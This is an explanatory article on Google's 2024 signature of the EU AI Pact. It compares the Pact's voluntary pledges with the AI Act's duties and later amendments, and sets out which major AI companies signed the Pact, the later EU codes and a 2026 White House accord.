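# Google's Signature of the EU AI Pact (September 2024)

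## The AI Pact and how Google came to sign it

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, encourages organisations to prepare for the AI Act before its duties apply to them. The AI Act is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Pact consists of an open network in which organisations exchange experience, and a set of written pledges for companies. On 25 September 2024 the Commission announced the first companies to sign the pledges, including Google. The pledges have no legal force, and they mostly cover work that the AI Act would later require.

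### The AI Act and its original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four categories according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which either serve a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or form part of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Chatbots and image generators generally fall under lighter transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. The Act leaves nearly all other systems, such as spam filters, unregulated. Its duties fall on two groups, and Google belongs to both: providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use such systems in their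 work.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and power products such as Google's Gemini. Legislators added the chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had none, after the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. The AI Office, a Commission department set up in early 2024, enforces that chapter and runs the Pact.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages over the following three years. In September 2024 the timetable stood as follows (the EU postponed the high-risk dates in 2026):

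| Date | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to ensure AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Some accounts from the time differ from this table. The European Commission's press release on the signing, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), gave the stages in months and left out AI literacy, although that duty was little more than four months away. Some news reports said all high-risk rules would apply after three years, which was right only for systems in regulated products.

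The law's main requirements for companies selling or using a high-risk system in a listed use would become binding two years after the law entered into force. The Commission designed the Pact for those two years.

### From a meeting with Google's chief executive to a draft text

Google was involved in the AI Pact from the time the idea became public. On 24 May 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, met several commissioners in Brussels, including Thierry Breton, then responsible for the EU's internal market. Breton said afterwards that he and Pichai had agreed "that we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable", and that they would work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, and Liboreiro (2023) noted in *'We can't afford to wait'* that a grace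 period of up to three years could follow its adoption.

It is hard to establish how much of the idea was Google's. Liboreiro wrote that the Commission and Google had both committed to crafting the pact, and Foo, of the Reuters news agency, also described it as a shared aim of Alphabet and the Commission. *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), from the regulatory news service MLex, attributes the initiative in its summary to Breton, who asked Pichai to help form the pact. All three accounts rest on Breton's statement, and Google did not immediately reply when Liboreiro asked for comment. The safest reading is that Breton announced a plan and said Pichai had agreed to it. That agreement does not explain why Google signed a particular text sixteen months later, because no text existed in May 2023.

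Breton had only a loose idea of what the pact would contain. He told a European Parliament committee that an interim rulebook could follow the "broad outlines" of the Act, and mentioned labelling AI systems as one possibility. He wanted "all major" AI companies inside and outside Europe to take part. Liboreiro said that a voluntary arrangement would inevitably have limited reach and effect.

The Commission invited organisations to express interest that November. It presented the Pact at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly, according to *Access Alert* (2023), a bulletin from the policy consultancy Access Partnership. The European Commission's call for interest, *AI Pact*, described the future pledges as "declarations of engagement" to work towards compliance, with details of what each company was doing or planning. A company could start modestly and set out how it would do more within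 a defined period. The Commission would collect and publish the pledges. In return, it offered to help companies understand the Act and to make their safeguards more visible. It also offered a "first-mover advantage" to those that shared their solutions early, but none of these offers is evidence of what persuaded any given company.

More than 550 organisations responded. The Commission planned to gather them in the first half of 2024 to collect ideas for the pledges, and to launch the Pact officially once legislators had adopted the Act. On 6 May 2024, a month before the European elections, it published further details and urged organisations to act early on the parts of the law that could curb misuse of AI during the campaign. The law firm Covington's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact* shows that the Pact already had its two-pillar structure by then.

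In early July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* that the Commission had postponed everything until the autumn to deal with more urgent matters. It had planned to discuss a first draft with potential signatories at workshops in June and July. The draft nevertheless went out on 22 July, with core commitments for every participant and separate pledges for organisations that develop AI systems and for those that deploy them. According to Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Commission took comments until 21 August, scheduled a workshop for 4 September and hoped to have its first signatories by October.

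The AI Office thus wrote one common text for all companies, whereas the November 2023 call had read more like an invitation for each company to describe its own plans. Interest kept growing. *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024) reported that on 1 August a Commission spokesperson put the number of interested companies at about 700 and said that the September workshop would discuss a new draft with a broader range of commitments. The Commission later wrote that the final version reflected stakeholders' feedback but did not say whose comments had led to which changes, so it is unknown whether Google sent any. The first companies had signed within three weeks of the date set for the workshop.

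### Joining the network and signing the pledges

Two quite different acts count as taking part in the Pact, so it is easy to overstate how many companies made promises under it.

Pillar I is a network open to any organisation, including charities, universities and public bodies, and to individual civil servants. Joining requires no specific commitments. Members attend webinars in which the AI Office explains the Act, and they can share their internal policies and practices, some of which the Office may publish. The Office also learns where organisations are having difficulty.

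Pillar II consists of pledges by companies that provide or deploy AI systems. Signatories accept three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map the systems likely to count as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among staff. They may add optional commitments. The European Commission states that the pledges "are not legally binding and do not impose any legal obligations on participants". The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress twelve months after their commitments were published. Companies can sign until the Act fully applies.

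The Pact's network has always been much larger than the group of companies that signed pledges, which includes Google. In the summer of 2024 about 700 companies had expressed interest in the Pact, and roughly a sixth as many signed in September. The gap later widened. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports 3,265 companies and organisations in the Pact, of which more than 230, or about 7 per cent, had signed pledges.

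### The signing on 25 September 2024

The Commission brought companies together in Brussels to mark the first signatures. In its press release, it reported "over a hundred" signatories, both multinationals and small and medium-sized European firms, from sectors including IT, telecoms, healthcare, banking, car-making and aeronautics. Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* put the number at 115 and named Google alongside Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Much of the press coverage focused on the companies that had not signed, especially Meta.

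According to the Commission, more than half of the signatories had taken on optional commitments, such as human oversight or the labelling of deepfakes, in addition to the core ones. The figure does not show which signatories did so.

When asked about the companies that had not signed, the Commission said that participation was voluntary and that the Pact helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* (Morucci, 2024) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as adding that "we encourage all companies to join this initiative". If the Act was going to require most of this work, Google and the other signatories were mainly offering to start sooner and to say so publicly.

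### What Google said, and did not say

No public statement by Google explaining why it signed has come to light. The company may have given a reason at the event or to a journalist, but the coverage of the day quotes none. In *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*, Kroet quoted statements from two other signatories, OpenAI and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, explaining their decisions. Google did explain a later signature. In July 2026, Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, announced on the company's blog that it was signing a voluntary code on AI-generated content, and explained why. The post, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented this as building on Google's 2025 signature of another code, for general-purpose AI models.

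It is also unclear which Google company signed. As of July 2026, the Commission's list identifies the company only as "Google", while Amazon's entry, "Amazon (Amazon Europe Core)", names a legal entity. Like Google, Microsoft, IBM and most other large firms appear under their trade names. Because the pledge cannot be enforced in court, the signatory's legal identity matters less than it would in a contract, but it still bears on whether the promises to map high-risk systems and train staff cover a single European subsidiary or the whole group. The Commission's press release also did not name anyone who signed or spoke for Google.

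While the AI Act was still being negotiated, Google's president of global affairs told a business audience in Brussels that the race "should be for the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations". In the speech, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Walker (2023) also called for proportionate, risk-based rules that build on existing ones. He spoke a week after Access Partnership reported that the Pact had opened to interested companies.

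By the following summer the Act was law and Google was preparing for it. On 15 July 2024 Manfra (2024), head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to businesses, described a company-wide readiness programme in *Navigating the EU AI Act*. Manfra wrote that legal staff were analysing the Act and working its requirements into Google's policies and contracts, compliance staff were assessing risks, and engineers were incorporating the rules on testing, monitoring and documentation. Manfra gave no dates or results and was writing for customers who wanted reassurance, so the post is weak evidence of how far the work had got. But it appeared a week before the Commission sent out the draft pledges, and it does not mention the Pact. By Google's own account, then, at least some of the preparation that the pledges call for was under way before there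 was a text to sign, so later compliance work at Google cannot simply be credited to the signature.

Six days after the signing, Google published two documents on European AI policy. One was a blog post by its president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* (Brittin, 2024). Brittin complained that the EU had introduced more than 100 pieces of legislation affecting the digital economy since 2019, and that their complexity was a greater problem than their number. Brittin urged a move away from a "regulatory-first approach". The post does not mention the pledges Google had signed the week before.

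The longer document, an "AI Opportunity Agenda" for the EU, was milder about the Act. In it, Google (2024) wrote that it "agrees with the aim of the AI Act — to promote public trust in AI", and asked the EU to concentrate on "proportionate implementation". It wanted the AI Office to stay consistent with emerging international standards and existing voluntary commitments, so that companies would not face different rules in each market. It also argued that regulation should address the risk of particular applications rather than the underlying technology or language model. This is close to the reasoning behind the Act's risk categories, but it fits poorly with the separate chapter on general-purpose models, which binds Google as a developer of them.

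Google took the same position in the November 2024 version of *Transparency in Europe*, its page on its EU lobbying. It welcomed "proportional, risk-based regulations such as the EU AI Act", as long as they left room for innovation. The page does not mention the Pact either.

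## What the pledge text asked of Google, compared with the law

In September 2024 the AI Office issued a single text for all signatories, with three core commitments and seventeen optional ones. The commitment on staff training was weaker than the AI Act's requirement at the time. The commitment on high-risk systems covered groundwork that companies would need to do before the Act's rules applied. The EU has since postponed those rules, so that part of Google's pledge is still in effect, but the law does not yet require it.

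### The terms of the promise

Under the AI Office's text (2024), signatories agreed to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, so a company that tried seriously and failed would have kept its promise. The words "contribute to" weaken the commitment further. The AI Office explained that some organisations cannot meet a commitment alone because of their position in the supply chain. For instance, a company that buys an AI system may depend on the seller for information about it. Another qualifier, "to the extent feasible", applies to the mapping of high-risk systems and to all the optional commitments. The text does not define any of these phrases or set a minimum.

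The promise starts when a company submits its commitments and ends with "the entry into application of the relevant provisions of the AI Act". The text gives no calendar date, so the end date moves whenever the EU changes the Act's timetable.

The pledge text covers reporting in one sentence. Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they intend to meet, and to report on the outcome twelve months after publication. The text does not prescribe a format, provide for an outside check or mention a second report. It contains no penalty, which fits the Commission's description of the pledges as not legally binding.

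### The core commitments beside the legal duties

After Google signed the pact, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the AI Act. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Some secondary accounts give other dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the Omnibus's adoption to 29 May, but the regulation records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

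| Core commitment | Nearest duty as first enacted | The same duty after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance strategy | Quality management system, for providers of high-risk systems only; from 2 August 2026 (listed uses, Annex III) or 2 August 2027 (regulated products, Annex I) | Same duty; from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Mapping of high-risk systems | Classification of each system by its provider; same dates as above | Same duty; same postponed dates |
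| AI literacy | Measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among staff; from 2 February 2025 | Measures to support the development of literacy; from 27 July 2026 |

The governance strategy is meant to foster the uptake of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the Act. The first is a business aim that a company selling AI hardly needs a pledge to pursue. The Act does not require a general "governance strategy". Its closest equivalent is the quality management system, a set of documented procedures that providers use to keep their high-risk systems compliant. This requirement is far more specific than the pledge but covers fewer companies, because the pledge also applies to signatories without high-risk systems. A company that wanted to base its strategy on the future requirement had little official material to work from. According to the European Parliament,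 the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

Under the mapping commitment, a signatory identifies the AI systems it provides or deploys "in areas that would be considered high-risk". The Act does not require a company-wide inventory, but each provider must decide whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the EU market. A provider that relies on an exemption for a system that falls under a listed use must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A company can hardly do this reliably without knowing which systems it has, so mapping them is a sensible first step.

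The word "areas" makes the commitment broad. Annex III names eight areas, including education and employment, but only certain uses within them count as high-risk. Read literally, the pledge covered every system Google provides or uses in those areas, including those that would turn out to be exempt. The Commission's summary is narrower and refers only to systems "likely to be categorised as high-risk". On either reading, Google did not have to publish the map or change any system on it.

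The pledge and the law are closest in wording on AI literacy. As first enacted, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The pledge was weaker and committed signatories only to "promote awareness and AI literacy". Under both, companies were to take account of employees' knowledge and training and the context in which they would use the systems. The pledge mattered on its own only until Article 4 began to apply.

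The Omnibus then weakened the legal duty to roughly match the pledge. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by saying that the stricter duty did not suit all companies and especially burdened smaller ones. That reason has little to do with Google, but the change still applies to it. Training staff remains a legal duty, so Google's current work on AI literacy does not show that it is doing more than the law requires.

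### The optional commitments

Ten of the optional commitments are for organisations that develop AI systems. Six of these concern how a company builds and supplies a system:

- identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- adopting policies to reduce those risks
- ensuring high-quality data for training and testing
- logging a system's operation so that others can trace it
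- informing deployers of its capabilities and limits
- providing for human oversight of high-risk systems

The other four concern openness towards the public. Developers can commit to designing systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to marking AI-generated content with watermarks or metadata. They can also commit to giving deployers the means to label deepfakes, and to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

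The seven commitments for deployers partly overlap with these. A deployer can promise to map risks to people's fundamental rights, arrange human oversight, label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and tell people when they are interacting with AI. It can also promise to explain decisions that harm someone's health, safety or rights, and to inform workers and their representatives when it introduces relevant AI systems in the workplace.

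As both a provider and a deployer, Google could have chosen commitments from both lists. The Commission's public list of signatories contains only names, so it does not show whether Google chose any. The optional commitments are more heavily qualified than the core ones. They apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations", and a developer could limit logging to "certain" systems of its choice.

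Some of these promises are now legal requirements. The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 August 2026, though the Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. This duty would therefore have superseded any pledge by Google to mark such content. Human oversight of high-risk systems remains voluntary under the Act until December 2027 at the earliest.

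### Why the pledge does not cover Gemini as a model

A footnote excludes general-purpose AI models from the pledge. The AI Office wrote that codes of practice would "mostly" deal with the requirements for such models and that signatories should not include them in their commitments. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in July 2025.

The exclusion matters for Google because the name Gemini refers both to a family of models and to products that run on them. The pledge covers AI systems such as the Gemini chatbot or a feature that drafts emails with a Gemini model, but not, for example, testing a new Gemini model for dangerous capabilities. Google's signature is therefore not evidence of how the company would develop or test its most capable models, even though these were the AI technology it was becoming best known for.

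However, the exclusion does not remove every general-purpose product from the mapping exercise. Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if those materials present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. Google's advertising for a general assistant could therefore decide whether the assistant belongs on the map.

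### A hypothetical mapping exercise

Suppose that a company such as Google provides three tools: an assistant that drafts emails and documents, a tool that ranks job applicants, and a tool that scores exams. The example does not describe actual Google products. It follows the approach in the Commission's draft guidelines of identifying each tool's intended purpose, then checking it against the uses listed in Annex III, and then considering whether an exemption applies.

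| Tool | Listed use | Likely result | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | None, if the provider clearly limits its purpose to drafting | Not high-risk | Marketing it for tasks such as assessing job applicants |
| Applicant-ranking tool | Recruitment and selection | High-risk | Reducing it to filing CVs or scheduling interviews |
| Exam-scoring tool | Evaluation of learning outcomes | High-risk, if scores count towards a final grade | Reducing it to averaging marks that teachers have given |

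The ranking tool is the clearest case. The European Commission gives almost the same example in its guidance on employment. It treats the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can overrule the ranking. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it has no influence on who gets the job.

Whether exam-scoring software is high-risk depends more on the setting. The European Commission lists grading tools as high-risk if the results count towards a final evaluation, but not language-learning apps that people use voluntarily and that don't lead to a recognised qualification. A program that only calculates a weighted average is exempt because it performs a "narrow procedural task".

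The drafting assistant shows why mapping AI systems requires judgement. If it helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy, it is not high-risk, because the employer is not involved in its use. If it corrects the wording of an exam a teacher has already written, the provider can rely on an exemption for tools that improve completed human work. But if the company connects the assistant to the ranking tool so that its summaries of CVs feed into the scores, the Commission would assess the combination as one high-risk system. The exemptions are also unavailable for any system listed in Annex III that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance or behaviour.

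Google and the other first signatories did not have this guidance when they began. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission was due to issue guidelines on 2 February 2026 but did not publish the draft until 19 May, almost twenty months after the signing. Even the final guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An incomplete or mistaken map from 2025 would therefore not in itself show bad faith.

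### How the postponement lengthened the pledge

When Google signed, the rules for listed high-risk uses were about 22 months away and those for regulated products about 34. The Omnibus extended these periods to about 38 and 46 months from the signing. It postponed both the classification rules and the requirements for high-risk systems, so Google has no duty under the Act to classify its systems until December 2027. The pledge lasts until the relevant provisions apply, so the natural reading is that Google's promise to map those systems continues until then. The Commission has not asked signatories to renew their promises, and no court is likely to rule on whether Google's still applies.

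The pledge also covers systems that may never fall under the law's high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in listed uses that are on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will face those requirements only if their providers substantially modify them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The mapping commitment has no exception for older systems, so it would cover a recruitment tool that Google launched in 2025 and whose design it left unchanged, even though the tool might stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

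The text provides for only one report, after twelve months, despite the longer period. The Commission scheduled that report for December 2025. In the two years between then and the date the rules for listed uses apply, Google could stop or reverse its preparations without having to say so under the Pact.

### The AI Office as Google's supervisor

The Omnibus also changed who will check Google's compliance. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider, or by another company in the same undertaking, which broadly means the same corporate group. It therefore makes little difference whether one Alphabet company develops Gemini and another builds the product. The Office also supervises AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law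 on online services. These include Google Search and YouTube.

Much of Google's AI business falls under one or both of these headings, but national authorities still supervise systems built on a provider's own model when they are used in regulated products, such as medical devices, or in critical infrastructure. They also supervise most outside users. If Google built the hypothetical exam-scoring tool on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise Google as the tool's provider, while a national authority would supervise a school that used it. If an independent company built a similar tool on Gemini, a national authority would supervise that company.

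The AI Office, which wrote the pledges and receives the reports, will also decide whether Google has classified many of its products correctly. As a supervisor, it can inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines, along with daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. The Pact pledges are not binding in this way. Google's map could still be useful to the company if the Office later questioned a classification, but the pledge does not oblige Google to hand it over.

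### Whether so hedged a text demanded anything

Google arguably promised very little. The pledge text contains no measure of success, so a company could hold a few training sessions, list some of its systems, adopt a strategy document and plausibly say that it had made its best efforts. Nobody could show that it had broken the pledge. The Commission's descriptions make the Pact sound firmer than it is. On its web page about the Pact, the Commission says that the pledges contain "concrete actions" and a timeline, but the common text has no timeline and only gives companies a chance to explain their plans "in general terms". On its *AI Act* page, the Commission says that the Pact invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations, but signatories agreed to work towards some of them.

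The Commission defends the Pact as a means of preparation rather than enforcement, arguing that companies need time to build internal processes, train staff and assess their own systems. Loose wording suits that purpose because the text had to work for both multinationals and small firms that buy all their AI from others. Stricter terms might have kept many of the smaller firms away.

This reply is reasonable for the Pact as a whole but less convincing for Google, which develops its own models, builds products on them and uses AI in its own work. It therefore rarely needs to "contribute to" a commitment that only someone else can meet. It also had the staff to do the work, since its readiness programme for the Act was already under way. Google could have accepted firmer terms than the AI Office offered, and the pledge text allowed it to publish more detail than the minimum.

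The Commission's argument is strongest on mapping. The pledge committed Google to identifying its high-risk systems before the law required it, and the postponement has made that early work more valuable to anyone affected by those systems in the meantime. Its practical value depends on whether Google drew up a map and kept it current, which the wording of the pledge cannot show.

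## Who signed, who did not, and the reasons they gave

Google signed the AI Pact alongside Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Meta, Apple, Anthropic, X, TikTok and the French AI company Mistral did not sign, and only Meta gave a reason. Anthropic, Mistral and Meta have each signed at least one of the EU's two later voluntary codes on AI, though Meta signed only one section of one code. Google signed both codes and publicly criticised each.

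### The missing companies

News reports from September 2024 each named only some of the companies that had not signed. Stieffatre mentioned Meta and Mistral, and The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* added Anthropic and TikTok. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, also named Elon Musk's X. Aleph Alpha and Cohere, specialist AI developers outside the largest American firms, were among the first to sign, according to DIGITIMES's *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact*.

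Kroet reported on the day that the Commission expected more companies to join, and the list of signatories has roughly doubled since. None of the six was on it in late July 2026. The Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, but a delay in updating the list can hardly explain an absence of 22 months.

Many headlines made the absences sound like a rebuff. The Independent wrote that Apple and Meta had "rejected" the Pact, although it quoted only Meta, which had left open the possibility of joining. The Reuters headline, *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (Varghese, 2024), was closer to what Meta had said. Bustamante's article also misstates the Pact's content, saying that signatories must prohibit certain biometric systems. The pledge text contains no such commitment.

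### Meta's reason for staying out

The day before the signing, a Meta spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules and was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time". Meta did not rule out joining the Pact later. The Independent printed a fuller version of the statement, in which the spokesperson added that AI could do much for European innovation and competition, and that the EU risked missing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

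The best argument for Meta's position is that the law binds companies whether or not they sign. Politico, quoted by 9to5Mac, wrote that all companies would have to comply with the rules listed in the Pact anyway. A company already preparing for the Act would then gain little from signing, and it would have to write a report. The Commission largely conceded this point when it defended the Pact.

This argument works well for AI literacy, which soon became a legal duty for both Meta and Google, but less well for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the rules for those systems, so Google's promise to map its systems now goes further than what the law requires of Meta.

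In its statement, Meta also did not explain why it could not sign the pledge while preparing for the Act. The pledge covered early steps in the same compliance work, and Google, which was also preparing for the Act, signed it. Meta's reason explains only why it might have seen little benefit in signing.

An appeal to the law is also hard to check until regulators enforce that law. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who had criticised the Act for letting companies decide whether their systems are high-risk. Shrishak said the law's worth would depend on strong enforcement.

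Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) suggested another possible explanation. Outside developers could adapt Llama, Meta's family of AI models, with relatively little control by Meta, which might make risks harder for the company to map. Meta did not give this reason, and it is not very convincing. The pledge excluded general-purpose models and covered only systems that the signatory itself provided or deployed, so Meta would not have had to map what other companies built with Llama.

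Meta was also in a wider dispute with European regulators. It had paused the launch of its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection authority intervened over its use of people's data for training. In July 2024, Meta said it would delay releasing its next models in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The dispute may have made Meta less willing to sign, but its statement about the Pact did not mention it.

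### What the other companies said

A Mistral spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company would not sign, but the report gives no reason. AppleInsider reported that Apple had not explained its absence either, and noted that Apple had accepted voluntary AI safeguards in the United States. Apple therefore probably did not stay out because of a general dislike of voluntary commitments. At the time, Apple was withholding some AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, but there is no evidence that this dispute kept it out of the Pact. There is no known public explanation from Anthropic, X or TikTok.

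The signatories also said little about their reasons. OpenAI's head of policy for Europe said the Pact's core priorities "align with our mission". Snap said its "values and ongoing efforts" already fitted the aims of the AI Act. Both companies presented the pledge as continuing their existing work, which gives little reason to think that signing changed their behaviour. The day before the event, a Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company would sign, but Bloomberg reported no explanation.

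Reputation also gave companies a reason to sign. Bloomberg noted that the EU had a habit of naming and shaming technology companies that avoided its voluntary schemes. When Twitter, now X, left a code on disinformation in 2023, Breton tweeted "you can run but you can't hide". Ceyhun Pehlivan, a technology lawyer at Linklaters, told Bloomberg that signing the Pact would build trust among customers, investors and regulators, while companies that stayed out might face pressure from their peers. Google had as much reason as any large company to want that goodwill, though no evidence shows that this motive decided its choice to sign.

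### The General-Purpose AI Code in 2025

In July 2025 the same companies faced a more demanding choice, whether to sign the GPAI Code, which covers the models that the Pact had left out. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of such models, and one on safety and security for those with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it brings a legal advantage that the Pact does not. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, whereas non-signatories must do so "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Non-signatories could also expect more inspections, according to Kroet's *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*.

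Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. It accepted the Code in full and did not opt out of any measures, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). In its statement, Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final text was better than the first version but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing AI development in Europe. It had three specific concerns:

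- departures from EU copyright law
- steps that slow approvals
- requirements that expose trade secrets

Google also said it wanted the Code to promote access to AI tools in Europe. Google, which sells such tools, forecast that deploying them rapidly could add 8 per cent, or €1.4 trillion, a year to the European economy by 2034. It apparently never gave a public reason for signing the Pact, as it did for the Code.

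Meta had refused to sign the Code of Practice twelve days earlier. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). In 2024, Meta had said only that it had other priorities.

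If Kaplan was right about the Code's scope, Meta had a good reason not to sign, because signatories would be accepting duties that legislators had not imposed. Kaplan did not specify in the quoted remarks which measures he meant. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Their endorsement does not settle whether the Code requires more than the law does.

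Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Google also had concerns about copyright but accepted that chapter.

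Anthropic and Mistral, which had stayed out of the Pact, signed the whole Code. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported Anthropic's decision on 22 July and said that Mistral had already committed to signing. Apple is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### The Transparency Code in 2026

Google and Meta both signed the Transparency Code in July 2026. The code helps companies meet the Act's duties to mark and label AI-generated content, which apply to companies whether or not they sign. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

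The two companies also had similar reservations. In Google's announcement, Massin warned that more regulatory complexity could undermine Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification while the technology was still developing, and that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Four days later, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, Reinisch (2026), made much the same points about a growing number of labels and extra complexity for providers.

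Meta's decision to sign the Transparency Code is consistent with its earlier refusal to sign the GPAI Code. As PPC Land explained, the GPAI Code covers AI models, including their documentation, copyright policies and most serious risks, while the Transparency Code covers the content they produce. Signing also had a practical benefit, because non-signatories must prove to the authorities that their own methods work at least as well as the code's.

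The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories in November, including Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple, Amazon, xAI, X and TikTok were not among them. The Code's section for providers covers machine-readable marks and detection tools, and its section for deployers covers visible labels for deepfakes and some AI-generated text. Google and Meta are listed only under the providers' section. Google said simply that it was signing the Code, which makes its commitment sound broader than it is.

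### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the signatories included Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the results. The AI Pact does not require an outside audit. But like the Pact, the accord has no legal force, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) noted, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

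According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, also traced the idea to that dinner, citing an unnamed source.

Meta evidently accepts some voluntary pledges, including at least one of the EU's, since it signed the Transparency Code. It has not publicly explained why it preferred the accord to the Pact. It may have done so because it had influenced the accord's wording, or because the accord said only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time, while the Pact prepared companies for a law already in force.

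Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Pact, but they attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Stan.

### What signing the Pact predicted

The table compares ten prominent companies. "No" means that a company is not on the official list or, for the accord, not among the reported signatories. It does not necessarily mean that the company refused.

| Company | AI Pact | GPAI Code | Transparency Code | White House accord |
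|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
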